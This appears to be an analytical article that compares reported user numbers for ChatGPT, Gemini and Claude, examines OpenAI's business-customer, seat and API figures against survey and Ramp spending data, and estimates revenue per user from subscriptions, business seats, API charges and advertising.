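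### From weekly to monthly users

OpenAI counts weekly users while Google counts monthly users, and two services with the same weekly total can have very different monthly totals. Suppose one app has 100 people who use it every day, giving it 100 weekly users and 100 monthly users. Another app has 60 daily users and 160 people who open it once every four weeks, 40 in each week. It also has 100 weekly users, but 220 monthly users.

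In general, if $W$ is the average number of weekly users and $r$ is the share of a month's users who are active in an average week, the monthly total is

$$M = \frac{W}{r}$$

In a four-week month, $r$ must be between 25%, when nobody comes back for a second week, and 100%, when everybody comes back every week. Neither OpenAI nor Google publishes $r$. The table below applies the same values to both companies' figures.

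| $r$ | ChatGPT's monthly users, if 1.2 billion are weekly | Gemini's weekly users, if 1 billion are monthly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.2 billion | 1 billion |
| 90% | 1.33 billion | 900 million |
| 80% | 1.5 billion | 800 million |
| 70% | 1.71 billion | 700 million |
| 60% | 2 billion | 600 million |
| 25% | 4.8 billion | 250 million |

The last row is impossible in practice because only about 4.6 billion people are online in places where OpenAI offers ChatGPT. Anything from 60% to 90% seems reasonable for a popular chatbot, so estimates of ChatGPT's monthly users could differ by almost 700 million.

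Even so, the two companies' figures show that ChatGPT is ahead. ChatGPT can't have fewer monthly users than weekly ones, so it had at least 1.2 billion a month in the autumn of 2026. Gemini had 950 million monthly users in July and "more than one billion" in October, and Alphabet would surely have said so if it had passed 1.2 billion. ChatGPT therefore has more monthly users, and also more weekly users, because Gemini's weekly total can't exceed its monthly one. The lead was much less certain at the end of July, when ChatGPT's one billion guaranteed a lead of only 5%.

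Duplicate accounts could in theory reverse ChatGPT's lead over Gemini. If ChatGPT's monthly total were 1.5 billion and Gemini had no duplicates, a third of ChatGPT's total would have to be duplicates for the two to be level. That is a large share, and Gemini's total probably includes duplicates too, because many people have more than one Google account.

The size of ChatGPT's lead over Gemini depends on whose figures are used. Sensor Tower applied the same method to both products in May 2026 and estimated 1.1 billion monthly users for ChatGPT and 662 million for Gemini, a lead of 66%. The News in Data notes that Google's own figure for that month was 900 million, more than a third higher than Sensor Tower's. Sensor Tower's panel may miss people who reach Gemini through the power button, or Google may count very brief use. The lead in May falls to about 32% if we use Google's figure for Gemini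 and calculate ChatGPT's monthly total from OpenAI's weekly one at an $r$ of 80%.

### Visits, time and searches

OpenAI has claimed a much larger lead in usage than in user numbers, which don't measure how much each person uses an app. When it announced its funding round on March 31, 2026, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had six times the monthly web visits and mobile sessions of the next largest AI app, and four times the time spent. It didn't name the app or the source of the data.

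If the next app was Gemini, ChatGPT's 66% lead in users and sixfold lead in visits would mean that its average user made about 3.6 times as many visits. Each visit would be about two-thirds as long, because ChatGPT had six times the visits but four times the total time. But a comparison of web visits and app sessions may leave out the use of Gemini inside Gmail, Chrome and other Google products.

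OpenAI's claim that time spent on ChatGPT was "4x the next largest AI app and 4x all others combined" also has a problem. Taken exactly, it means that the second-largest app accounts for all the time spent on ChatGPT's rivals, which leaves nothing for the rest. Even if the true ratios were 4.4 and 3.6 before rounding, the third-largest app and everything below it would together have only about a fifth of the second-largest app's time. That seems too low for a group that would include Claude, Grok, Copilot and DeepSeek, so one of the two ratios is probably wrong.

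The claims may also have quickly become outdated. Rijo reports that the measurement company Comscore tracked prompts to seven assistants in the United States and found that ChatGPT's share fell from 70% in January 2026 to 50% in June, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. ChatGPT's share therefore went from about four times Gemini's to 1.7 times. Comscore gave no panel sizes or margins of error, and these figures cover only one country.

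ChatGPT's share can fall without people using it less. If Americans sent 40% more prompts in June than in January, ChatGPT would have received the same number in both months and Gemini about two and a half times as many in June. Some evidence suggests that people add a second chatbot without giving up the first. According to Sensor Tower data in PYMNTS, Americans who used ChatGPT and installed Claude in early 2026 spent 5% less time on ChatGPT in the following month than their monthly average over the previous eight months. Without the same figure for people who didn't install Claude, it's hard to know whether Claude caused even that drop.

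#### A fifth of Google?

OpenAI's Adam Fry also said at the New York event on November 2 that ChatGPT handled about 20% as many search-type queries as Google. The claim appears in 金融界's *OpenAI消费者产品负责人称，ChatGPT周活跃用户达12亿、过去60天新增约2亿* (2026), a brief item its publisher labels AI-generated. Schwartz's headline from the same week has the same number.

This can be checked against usage figures. Google said in March 2025 that it handled more than five trillion searches a year, or about 13.7 billion a day, and a fifth of that is 2.7 billion. If users still sent 26 messages a week each, as in mid-2025, ChatGPT would now receive about 4.5 billion messages a day, and around 60% of them would have to be search-type queries to reach 2.7 billion. Writing, images, programming and data analysis made up 35% of messages on individual plans in September 2026, so nearly everything else would have to count as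 search, including requests for practical advice that few people would have typed into Google.

The actual requirement is even higher because Google's volume has grown since March 2025. Pichai said in October that search queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years, Xinhua reported. Either Fry was using a very broad definition or people now send ChatGPT many more messages than they did in 2025. Google's growth also makes it unlikely that ChatGPT's queries have mostly been diverted from Google, although some of Google's new queries are follow-up questions in AI Mode.

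### How fast the rivals are growing

Gemini and ChatGPT grew at nearly the same rate over the past year. Gemini's monthly total rose 54% from October 2025 to October 2026, and ChatGPT's weekly total rose 50% from October 2025 to September 2026. ICAI reported that Gemini was growing five times as fast as ChatGPT, but its report covered only a few months of 2025. Gemini was growing faster until the summer, but between the July and October reports it added about 50 million users, or 5%, while ChatGPT grew 20%.

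Gemini's users may also be coming back more often. Pichai said in July that its daily users had tripled in a year. Monthly users slightly more than doubled from the 450 million Google reported in July 2025, so the share of them who open Gemini on a given day must have risen by around 40%. Google didn't say what that share was, and Rijo found no daily total in the October documents either.

Claude has grown much faster than ChatGPT, from a much smaller base. According to Similarweb estimates reported in The News in Data, monthly use of Claude's mobile app rose from 9 million people to 157 million in the year to August 2026. That is a 17-fold increase, with users doubling about every three months, compared with about every 20 months for ChatGPT. ChatGPT still added more users in a year, about 400 million compared with Claude's 148 million. At the same rate, Claude's app would have 2.7 billion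 users after another year, so its growth has to slow soon.

The other estimates for Claude are hard to reconcile. PYMNTS gives 56 million monthly users in the second quarter of 2026, up about 640% in a year. That implies 7.6 million a year earlier, close to Similarweb's 9 million. After that, either the app's user numbers nearly tripled over the summer or the two methods began to give different results. If Sensor Tower's 245 million for May includes the website, more than three-quarters of Claude's users never opened the app that month, compared with about a tenth of ChatGPT's. Many people use Claude for work at a computer, which could explain part of the difference, but hardly all of it.

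Microsoft's latest growth figure is for customers who pay by usage. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that their number rose more than 75% in the quarter to September 30, again without a total.

### The speed records

In its March funding announcement, OpenAI said that it had been the fastest technology platform to reach 10 million and 100 million users, and would soon be the fastest to reach a billion weekly users. If sign-ups count, Meta's Threads has beaten the first two records. Threads, which lets people join with their Instagram account, passed 10 million sign-ups within hours of its launch in July 2023 and 100 million in five days. The third claim is hard to compare with other platforms because hardly any company publishes weekly totals.

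The News in Data counted the months from each product's launch to its first billion users.

| Product | Launch | Months to a billion | Users counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | Sep 2023 | 20 | monthly |
| Gemini, launched as Bard | Mar 2023 | about 41 | monthly |
| ChatGPT | Nov 2022 | about 44 | weekly |
| TikTok, outside China | Sep 2017 | 49 | monthly |
| Instagram | Oct 2010 | 92 | monthly |
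| Facebook | Feb 2004 | 103 | monthly |

The News in Data reports that ChatGPT reached one billion weekly users in August 2026, using a later statement from OpenAI rather than Friar's essay of July 31. The difference is too small to change the number of months ChatGPT took to reach that figure.

ChatGPT is third on this list but would rank higher by monthly users. If 80% of its monthly users were active each week, it passed a billion monthly users in October 2025, when it had 800 million weekly users, after about 34 months. At 90% it would have taken 39 months, and at 70% it would have taken 32. In each case it would have been faster than Gemini but slower than Meta AI, which started inside apps with billions of users. AI Mode was faster still if counted from its worldwide expansion in October 2025, passing a billion monthly users within nine months.

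#### Facebook

Facebook announced a billion monthly users in October 2012, more than eight and a half years after its launch on February 4, 2004. AFP's report on the July announcement, carried by CTV News, said Facebook took six years to reach a billion users.

AFP didn't explain its figure, but it probably counted from September 2006, when Facebook opened to anyone aged 13 or over with an email address. That was almost exactly six years before October 2012. Facebook had admitted only Harvard students at first, then added other universities, schools and some workplaces. ChatGPT was open to the public from its first day, so six years is arguably the fairer comparison, but it isn't the time Facebook took "after launching".

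Facebook reached a billion weekly users some time between October 2012, when it announced a billion monthly users, and August 2015, when Zuckerberg announced that a billion people had used it in a single day. That was between 103 and 138 months after its 2004 launch, compared with 44 months for ChatGPT.

How long TikTok took to reach a billion users also depends on the starting date. PYMNTS wrote that TikTok, Google Maps, Instagram and YouTube each needed at least five years, whereas The News in Data puts TikTok at just over four. TikTok announced in September 2021 that it had reached a billion, four years after the international app came out and five after its Chinese version, Douyin. TikTok also took over the users of Musical.ly, an older video app, in 2018.

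#### Google Maps

Google Maps held the previous record, at around five years, according to the June coverage of Sensor Tower's estimate. That record is for mobile apps, so the five years must start later than February 2005, when Maps launched as a website. Five years after that launch, in early 2010, the world had far fewer than a billion smartphones.

Sensor Tower probably counted Google Maps' growth from one of two dates. Google released Maps for Android phones in 2008 and by 2013 was reporting a billion monthly users, though that figure covered all devices. Google's own iPhone app came out only in December 2012, because until then Apple had made the iPhone's map app itself, using Google's data. Five years from that date is late 2017. In either case, Maps had an advantage because it came with most Android phones, while most people had to download ChatGPT.

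#### A bigger internet

All these comparisons of speed favor later entrants. The research firm Strategy Analytics estimated that the number of smartphones in use first passed a billion in 2012, so a phone app would have needed to be on nearly every smartphone to have a billion users that year. More than four billion people have a smartphone today, and ChatGPT's app needed fewer than a quarter of them to reach a billion users.

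A billion weekly users in July 2026 was about 22% of the people online in places where OpenAI offers ChatGPT. By a rough estimate, Facebook had about 21% of the people it could reach when it announced 300 million users in September 2009. About 1.8 billion people were online that year, but some 360 million of them were in China, which had blocked Facebook that July.

Facebook reached that point 67 months after its launch at Harvard but only 36 months after it opened to the public. ChatGPT took 44 months by weekly users and perhaps 34 by monthly users, the measure Facebook used. Going by monthly users and counting from the day anyone could join, the two spread at about the same speed.

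## What two million businesses means

OpenAI's *1 million business customers* (2025), posted on November 5, contains the nearest thing to a definition of the two million figure, which came almost nine months later. The company wrote that the earlier million included "all organizations that actively pay OpenAI for business use". They could be paying for the API or for ChatGPT for Work, then a collective name for the workplace plans.

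A business therefore has to pay to be counted, so a firm whose employees all use free accounts isn't a customer. A firm that gets the models through another company apparently isn't one either, because OpenAI wrote that the million customers were using it "directly". Intercom, for example, sells a customer-service agent called Fin that runs on OpenAI's models. Intercom is a customer, but the businesses that buy Fin aren't unless they also pay OpenAI.

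A business's size makes no difference to the count. Lowe's, an American home-improvement chain, gives staff in more than 1,700 stores an assistant that runs on OpenAI's models, and it presumably counts once, just like a design studio with two ChatGPT seats. A sole trader who pays for the API or a workplace plan would probably count too, though OpenAI didn't mention sole traders. Someone who runs a one-person business on a personal Plus subscription probably wouldn't. OpenAI may struggle to tell a self-employed developer from a hobbyist when both buy API tokens with a credit card.

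OpenAI also didn't say how recently a customer must have paid to be counted. If a multinational's offices in five countries each signed up separately, they could count as one customer or five.

OpenAI's July 31 essay doesn't mention this rule. Friar wrote that the models "reach" more than two million businesses, which is looser than "actively pay". If the total now included Fin's buyers, some of the growth since November would come from a wider definition. Nothing suggests that OpenAI changed the rule, and the simplest assumption is that it didn't, but the company hasn't confirmed this.

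### From one million to 2.5 million

Thirty-nine days after the July essay, on September 8, 2026, Friar put the total at 2.5 million. OpenAI repeated that figure, the latest available, at DevDay on September 29, according to IT之家.

Growth may not have sped up after July. If these totals are exact, OpenAI added about 114,000 businesses a month from November to July and then 390,000 a month until September. But "more than two million" could also describe 2.3 million, which is about where the total would have been on July 31 if it had risen steadily from one million on November 5 to 2.5 million on September 8.

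The August 13 announcement is harder to reconcile with the earlier one. If OpenAI's "twice as many as a year ago" refers to businesses, the company had about a million in August 2025, three months before it announced its first million. OpenAI may have reached a million that summer and waited to announce it, or it may have compared the new total with the last published one and rounded nine months up to a year. The second explanation seems likelier, since OpenAI had little reason to delay the announcement for three months.

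Doubling in under nine months is growth of about 157% a year, compared with 100% for doubling in a full year. If the second explanation is right, the announcement understated how fast the business was growing.

### Customers, seats, users and tokens

OpenAI also publishes figures for seats, weekly users of its agents and API volume, and people often confuse these with the number of customers.

| Date | Business customers | Seats | Weekly users of agents | API tokens a minute |
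|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2025 | | 5 million | | |
| Oct 2025 | | | | 6 billion |
| Nov 2025 | 1 million | 7 million | | |
| Feb 2026 | | 9 million | 1.6 million (Codex) | |
| Mar 2026 | | | 2 million (Codex) | 15 billion |
| Jul 2026 | 2 million | | 5 million (Codex) | |
| Sep 2026 | 2.5 million | | 35 million (Codex and ChatGPT Work) | |

A seat is one person's paid place on an organization's plan. TBPN Digest's *Sarah Friar* (2025), a summary of an August 2025 interview, reports five million "enterprise seats". Friar must have meant all the workplace plans, including those for small teams, because in November OpenAI reported seven million seats across those plans. That was up 40% in two months, which implies an earlier total of five million.

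By late February 2026, OpenAI was reporting nine million paying business users. The software vendor Panto correctly lists this figure on its blog separately from the one million business customers. The blog mr-branding (2026) misreported it as "nine million paying businesses", nine times the number of customers OpenAI had last announced. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a newer seat total, although it has updated its other business figures several times. Growth had already slowed from about a million seats a month in the autumn to about half a million over the winter.

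The number of Codex users rose much faster. Kahn (2026) reported 1.6 million at the beginning of March. By March 31, OpenAI had more than two million weekly Codex users, five times as many as three months earlier. OpenAI's *Next phase of enterprise AI* put the total at three million soon afterwards, and by July 9 it was over five million.

Most of July's five million Codex users were probably on individual plans, though many of them may have been using it for their jobs. Johnston and colleagues found a 17.3% rate of Codex use on organizations' plans. At that rate, nine million seats would include about 1.6 million Codex users, less than a third of July's total.

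The 35 million weekly users from September are also easy to mistake for 35 million seats, because two names are so similar. The figure counts users of "ChatGPT Work", the product for office tasks, which someone can use without their employer paying for anything. "ChatGPT for Work" was a name for the plans that organizations buy.

API volume measures how much text the API processes, not how many customers or people use it. Altman said in October 2025 that the API processed over six billion tokens a minute, according to WeRSM's *ChatGPT hits 800 million weekly active users*. By the end of March 2026, it processed more than 15 billion a minute, or about 22 trillion a day. One company that runs agents around the clock can use more tokens than thousands of companies that ask occasional questions, so the volume could have grown 2.5-fold without any new customers.

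A month before OpenAI announced one million business customers, Altman also said that four million developers had built with OpenAI. The two figures are compatible because "have built" covers anyone who ever tried the API, including people who never paid and multiple developers at the same firm.

### How many seats does a customer have?

In November 2025, OpenAI had seven million seats and one million customers, an average of seven seats per customer. The average for July 2026 can only be a guess. With two million customers and February's nine million seats, it would be 4.5. If OpenAI had kept adding half a million seats a month, it would have had nearly 12 million by the end of July, or about six per customer.

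Either number is small for a customer list that includes Cisco, Target and Morgan Stanley. In the following invented example, two million customers have nine million seats:

| Customers | Seats each | Total seats |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 30 | 3 million |
| 1,000,000 | 3 | 3 million |
| 899,000, API only | 0 | 0 |

The average is 4.5 seats, but no customer has four or five. If the 1,000 largest customers left, OpenAI would lose a third of its seats and the business count would fall by only 0.05%. If 100,000 of the API-only customers left, the count would fall by 5% and the number of seats wouldn't change. (Some API customers spend far more than others too, which the table ignores.)

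Spending data from Ramp suggest that the real distribution is at least this uneven. Ramp is an American company that sells corporate cards and expense-management software, so it can see which AI companies its customers pay. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 1% of businesses account for 80% of the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic get. In October 2026 the median firm spent $16.32 per employee on AI, while the median firm in the top 1% spent about $10,200, more than 600 times as much.

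If the same held for OpenAI's customers, 20,000 of the two million businesses would account for 80% of its revenue from businesses. The real concentration may be different, because the top 1% in Ramp's data are largely venture-backed technology and finance companies, and OpenAI's customers outside that data may not include a similar group.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports that between April 20 and November 22, 2026, weekly requests per active business user rose 1.4-fold and requests to OpenAI's most capable models rose 3.5-fold. The share of requests that went to those models therefore rose about 2.5-fold, so most of the increase in requests to them came from people choosing a stronger model or getting one by default. The figures are OpenAI's own and cover only active users, so they don't show how many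 paid seats go unused.

### How many businesses use AI at all?

The United States has a little over six million businesses with employees and nearly 30 million without. OpenAI's 2.5 million customers worldwide would be a small fraction of all businesses, but the figure is plausible only if enough businesses use AI. Estimates of the share that do range from a quarter to almost nine in ten.

The lowest estimate comes from the most representative survey, the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. According to *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026), the bureau contacts 200,000 of the 1.2 million businesses in its sample every two weeks, so each one answers at most once in twelve weeks. The survey asks whether the business used AI in the past two weeks and excludes businesses without employees.

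In the survey that closed on May 3, 2026, 19.8% of businesses reported using AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share was about twice as high in the information sector and 14% in retail. The consultancy Kent Applied compiled the official results in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which shows the national rate rising from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 25.0% in the two weeks to November 1, 2026.

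Two changes of wording make the survey's results harder to compare over time. Until November 2025, the bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, which left out tasks such as drafting emails. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share saying yes rose from around 12% in September 2025 to around 30% in February 2026, and the new question must account for much of the rise. Since October 19, 2026, because of an executive order, the bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. The first result under that wording was 24.2%, close to the previous 24.6%, so the new name seems to have had little effect on the results.

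Businesses in the survey have also predicted their own AI use fairly accurately. At the beginning of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to be using AI within six months, and adoption had reached that level by the end of June (Federal Reserve, 2026). More than 20% expected to use it in the first half of 2026, and 21.7% did by late June.

Large firms use AI much more than small ones. By early October 2026, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with between 21% and 24% in every size group below 50 employees. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, but that those firms had 32% of the employees.

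Surveys of executives and managers give far higher rates. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of firms actively used AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two-thirds of the executives used it themselves, but average use was only an hour and a half a week. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares several such estimates, including one from McKinsey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organization regularly used AI.

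| Estimate | Share using AI | Businesses covered | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, Nov 2026 | 25% | US businesses with employees | use in the past two weeks |
| Ramp, Oct 2026 | 57% | Ramp's US customers | a payment to an AI company that month |
| Yotzov and colleagues, early 2026 | 69% | firms of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries | active use |
| McKinsey, mid-2026 | nearly 90% | organizations of 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | regular use in at least one function |

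More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organizations with over $1 billion in revenue, which are very different from the typical business. McKinsey also sells advice on adopting AI, and Benaich is a technology investor, so both have some interest in AI adoption being high. However, Benaich makes the comparison carefully and warns against treating any of these percentages as a worldwide rate.

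Ramp's figure should be lower than the Census Bureau's, because it leaves out free tools. Instead it is more than twice as high, probably both because Ramp's customers are far from typical and because many people who answer the government's survey don't know what their colleagues use.

The Census Bureau's results are the best check on OpenAI's count. From mid-November 2025 to early October 2026, the share of US businesses using AI rose by 7.3 percentage points, which is equivalent to about 450,000 businesses. OpenAI's count rose by 1.5 million in roughly the same period. Even if all 450,000 had started paying OpenAI, they would account for 30% of that increase. The rest would have to come from firms that were already using AI, businesses without employees or other countries.

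TBPN Digest reports that 85% of ChatGPT's weekly users were outside the United States in August 2025. If the same were true of OpenAI's 2.5 million business customers, only 375,000 would be American, or about 6% of US businesses with employees. If half were American, the share would be 20%. Only 25% of businesses use any AI, so about 80% of those that do would have to be paying OpenAI. Unless the count includes a great many American sole traders, well under half of OpenAI's business customers are in the United States.

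### OpenAI and Anthropic

Among Ramp's customers, more American businesses paid OpenAI than any other AI company at the start of 2026. By the autumn, Anthropic had overtaken it. In October 2026, 44.8% of these businesses paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI.

Ramp covers more than 85,000 US businesses and counts any payment to an AI company during the month, however small. It can miss purchases made outside Ramp, which may include those a large company makes through its cloud provider. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, adds that the index leaves out AI features in other software. It also says that more than half of "all businesses" pay for AI, which is true only of Ramp's customers. Ramp sells software for controlling company spending, so worry about AI bills is good for its business, though that gives it no obvious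 reason to favor either company.

OpenAI's share rose through most of 2025 and then leveled off. Anthropic's share had been growing since 2024, and it sped up sharply in early 2026 and overtook OpenAI's. OpenAI then partly closed the gap over the summer, according to *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026), an August article on Ramp's data. In October the gap widened again, from 3.1 percentage points to 4.2, because Anthropic gained customers while OpenAI's share stayed flat. SpaceXAI grew fastest that month, from 4.1% to 6.3%.

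Businesses don't have to choose one company. The shares for OpenAI and Anthropic add up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% of Ramp's customers paid any AI company at all, so at least 28.6% must have paid both:

$$44.8 + 40.6 - 56.8 = 28.6$$

That is at least 70% of OpenAI's customers in the sample. So Anthropic's rise doesn't mean businesses dropped OpenAI, and it may not have lowered OpenAI's business count.

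More surprisingly, OpenAI's share of Ramp's customers has been roughly level since late 2025, while OpenAI's own count of business customers rose from one million to 2.5 million. If both are right, most of the new customers were outside Ramp's data. They could be abroad, very small, or developers who pay for the API with a personal card. A looser definition of "business" would produce the same pattern. OpenAI could settle this by publishing a breakdown of its business customers by country and size.

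An AI company could also have fewer business customers than its rival and still earn more from them if they included the biggest spenders, since 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue. Ramp's customers spent 2.1% more on OpenAI's tokens in October than in September, and 0.5% more on Anthropic's. A one-month difference of that size could easily reverse.

Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, so OpenAI's contest with Anthropic depends heavily on whether programmers prefer Codex or Claude Code. Customer service's share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Kharazian thinks this work suits cheaper, faster models, and expects SpaceXAI to push prices down for both companies. The average price of a million tokens had already fallen 21% in a month.

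OpenAI describes a much stronger year than Ramp's flat line suggests. Brockman said on November 4 that OpenAI's enterprise business, which now brings in most of the company's revenue, had doubled in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (2026), which relays Reuters. The number of businesses grew by perhaps a quarter in that time. If Brockman meant revenue, the average business paid about 60% more at the end of the quarter than at the beginning. Because spending is so concentrated, a few thousand large customers could account for most of that increase.

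## How users become revenue

OpenAI earns money from its models mainly through individual subscriptions, seats for organizations, API charges and advertising. Free users bring in money only through ads. *OpenAI*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, lists the current US prices.

| Route | Who pays | Price | Latest published size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual subscriptions | users | Go $8 a month, Plus $20, Pro $100, $200 or $500 | 50 million+ subscribers, Feb 2026 |
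| Business seats | organizations | $20–25 a month, or $100–125 for a Premium seat; Enterprise by negotiation | 9 million+ seats, Feb 2026 |
| API | developers | per million tokens: $2 in and $10 out for GPT-6.1 Sol, $0.10 and $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna | 15 billion+ tokens a minute, Mar 2026 |
| Advertising | advertisers | mostly by click or result | $1 billion annualized run rate, Aug 2026 |

An annualized run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a year, such as one month's revenue times twelve. OpenAI sets local prices for Go outside the United States. A business seat includes a certain amount of use, and organizations can buy credits when their staff need more. A company that uses Codex heavily can therefore pay much more without adding a seat.

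API customers pay separately for the text they send to a model and the text it generates. In Sacra's example, ten million tokens in and one million out cost $30 on Sol but only $1.50 on Luna, the smaller model. The number of tokens is therefore a poor guide to revenue. March's volume is equivalent to about 7.9 quadrillion tokens a year. At October's prices, that would bring in about $0.8 billion if it were all input to Luna and almost $16 billion if it were all input to Sol.

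### What share of users pay

According to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone*, ChatGPT had more than 50 million individual subscribers, 9 million paying business users and 900 million weekly users in February 2026. In December, OpenAI gave a single figure of more than 100 million paying subscribers and reported 1.2 billion weekly users.

The December figure comes from a press briefing on December 2, as 东方财富网's *ChatGPT付费用户突破1亿 OpenAI新智能体Dots扩大服务范围* (2026) confirms. OpenAI was promoting dots, assistants that keep working on a user's tasks between conversations, which became available on the Plus plan that day, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) cites Business Insider as reporting that the total combines individual and business subscriptions. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million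 Paid Plans* (Kowalski, 2026) adds that February's 50 million covered only individuals.

To compare the two months, February's business seats have to go in as well:

$$\frac{50 + 9}{900} \approx 6.6\% \qquad \frac{100}{1200} \approx 8.3\%$$

Leaving out the seats gives 5.6% for February and makes the rise look like 2.8 percentage points instead of 1.8. It also makes the number of paying users seem to have doubled, when it grew by about 69%.

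This assumes that OpenAI counted every business seat in December. If it counted each organization's plan once, businesses would make up at most about 2.5 million of the 100 million. The reports use "users", "subscribers" and "plans" interchangeably, but DoNews describes the 100 million as part of the weekly users, which fits a count of seats better.

OpenAI hasn't said how the total splits between individuals and businesses. If it kept adding half a million business seats a month, as it did last winter, it had about 14 million by December. That would leave 86 million individual subscribers, or 7.2% of weekly users. The share of weekly users with individual subscriptions must have risen from 5.6% unless the number of business seats nearly quadrupled.

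Individual subscriptions also seem to be ahead of an older forecast. iTiger's *OpenAI Projects 220M Paid ChatGPT Users by 2030* reports 35 million paying users in July 2025, about 5% of that summer's weekly users. At a constant growth rate, reaching the forecast 220 million by the end of 2030 would have required about 57 million by December 2026. But the forecast predates Go's worldwide launch, and Go costs less than half as much as Plus in the United States.

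### Revenue per user

OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $10 billion, up nearly 50% from the second, as The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* first reported. That is about $9 per user for the quarter, or $3 a month, based on 1.1 billion weekly users (midway between the July and September totals).

Hardly any user brings in $3 a month. More than half of revenue comes from businesses, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). The table below uses three assumptions: businesses brought in exactly half of revenue, ads brought in $0.25 billion (a quarter of their yearly run rate), and OpenAI had 70 million individual subscribers, which is between February's total and the December estimate above.

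| Group | Size | Revenue in the quarter | Revenue per member per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weekly users | 1.1 billion | $10 billion | $3 |
| Business customers | 2.5 million | $5 billion | $670 |
| Individual subscribers | 70 million | $4.75 billion | $23 |
| Everyone else | about 1 billion | $0.25 billion | $0.08 |

The average for subscribers is slightly higher than the price of Plus, even though many have the cheaper Go plan, so either Pro subscribers raise the average considerably or businesses provide well over half of revenue. Spending varies even more among businesses. If 1% of business customers account for 80% of spending, as they do in Ramp's data for OpenAI and Anthropic together, the top 1% pay more than $50,000 a month each and the rest pay about $135.

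The $3 average also includes revenue from API customers, whose own users probably aren't in ChatGPT's weekly total. If every free user left, revenue per remaining user would rise from $9 a quarter to almost $120, even though OpenAI would have lost its ad revenue and most of its future subscribers.

Still, revenue followed the number of users closely for two years. In January 2026 Friar published the revenue run rates for 2023 to 2025, which can be compared with the weekly user totals from around the same dates.

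| End of | Run rate | Weekly users | Run rate per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2 billion | 100 million | $20 |
| 2024 | $6 billion | 300 million | $20 |
| 2025 | $20 billion+ | about 860 million | $23 |
| Sep 2026 | $50 billion | 1.2 billion | $42 |

Friar used these run rates to argue that revenue "directly tracks available compute", because computing power grew 9.5-fold from 2023 to 2025 and revenue grew tenfold. But weekly users grew almost ninefold, so the same numbers could be used to argue that revenue tracks users. All three were growing quickly, and three data points can't show which caused which.

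In 2026 revenue grew much faster than the number of users, mostly because of business customers. OpenAI reported on March 31 that it was making $2 billion a month, with more than 40% from enterprise customers. It described API and Codex growth in the same paragraph, so "enterprise" probably includes the API. By the third quarter, revenue averaged $3.3 billion a month, about half from businesses. On these figures, business revenue rose from $0.8 billion to about $1.7 billion a month, which was nearly two-thirds of the total increase. Monthly revenue from everything else rose from $1.33 to about $1.50 per weekly user.

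### Advertising

Altman once promised to use ads only as a "last resort", according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026), but ChatGPT began showing them in February 2026. Ad revenue reached an annualized run rate of $100 million in under six weeks and $1 billion in under 200 days. By the end of August, ads were bringing in about $83 million a month, a little over 2% of OpenAI's total revenue. OpenAI said in December that the ad business was "scaling rapidly", but didn't give a newer figure.

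The ad system chooses an ad to match the conversation. In some countries, depending on the user's settings, it also uses their other activity in ChatGPT. OpenAI says that ads don't affect the answers and that advertisers can't see private conversations. In most campaigns, advertisers pay per click or bid for a result such as a purchase, so a large audience that ignores the ads earns OpenAI little.

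With a billion weekly users at the time, $1 billion a year was about $1 per user. One American on the Go plan pays as much in subscription fees as ads bring in from 96 such users. But OpenAI can't sell the whole audience to advertisers:

- As Radar Digital notes, only people on the Free and Go plans see ads.
- OpenAI was selling ads in just over 40 countries in August, and in 89 by October 21.
- It doesn't show ads to anyone it believes is under 18.
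- It blocks ads near sensitive subjects, including health, mental health and politics.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 60 million of the billion users in August were on plans without ads, 70% of the others lived in countries with ads, and 90% of those were adults. That would leave about 590 million people who could be shown ads, bringing in $1.70 a year each. The ban on sensitive subjects leaves this audience the same size but removes many chances to show them an ad. Health, for instance, was the biggest subject of American conversations in the Rutgers study.

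OpenAI's ad business may currently need new advertisers more than new users. Sacra cites a November report in The Information that OpenAI had signed agreements with Magnite and PubMatic, two companies that connect publishers with advertisers, to help fill unused ad space. If OpenAI has space it can't sell, another 100 million free users would partly just add to it. OpenAI has made it easier for advertisers to join by dropping its original minimum of $200,000 and letting small businesses buy ads themselves.

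### The case for a large free audience

Friar argues for free access on the grounds that people try ChatGPT, find it useful and then pay for more of it or take it to work. In January, Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026) quoted her as saying that OpenAI's mission was "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay". Ads would help fund access for people who can't.

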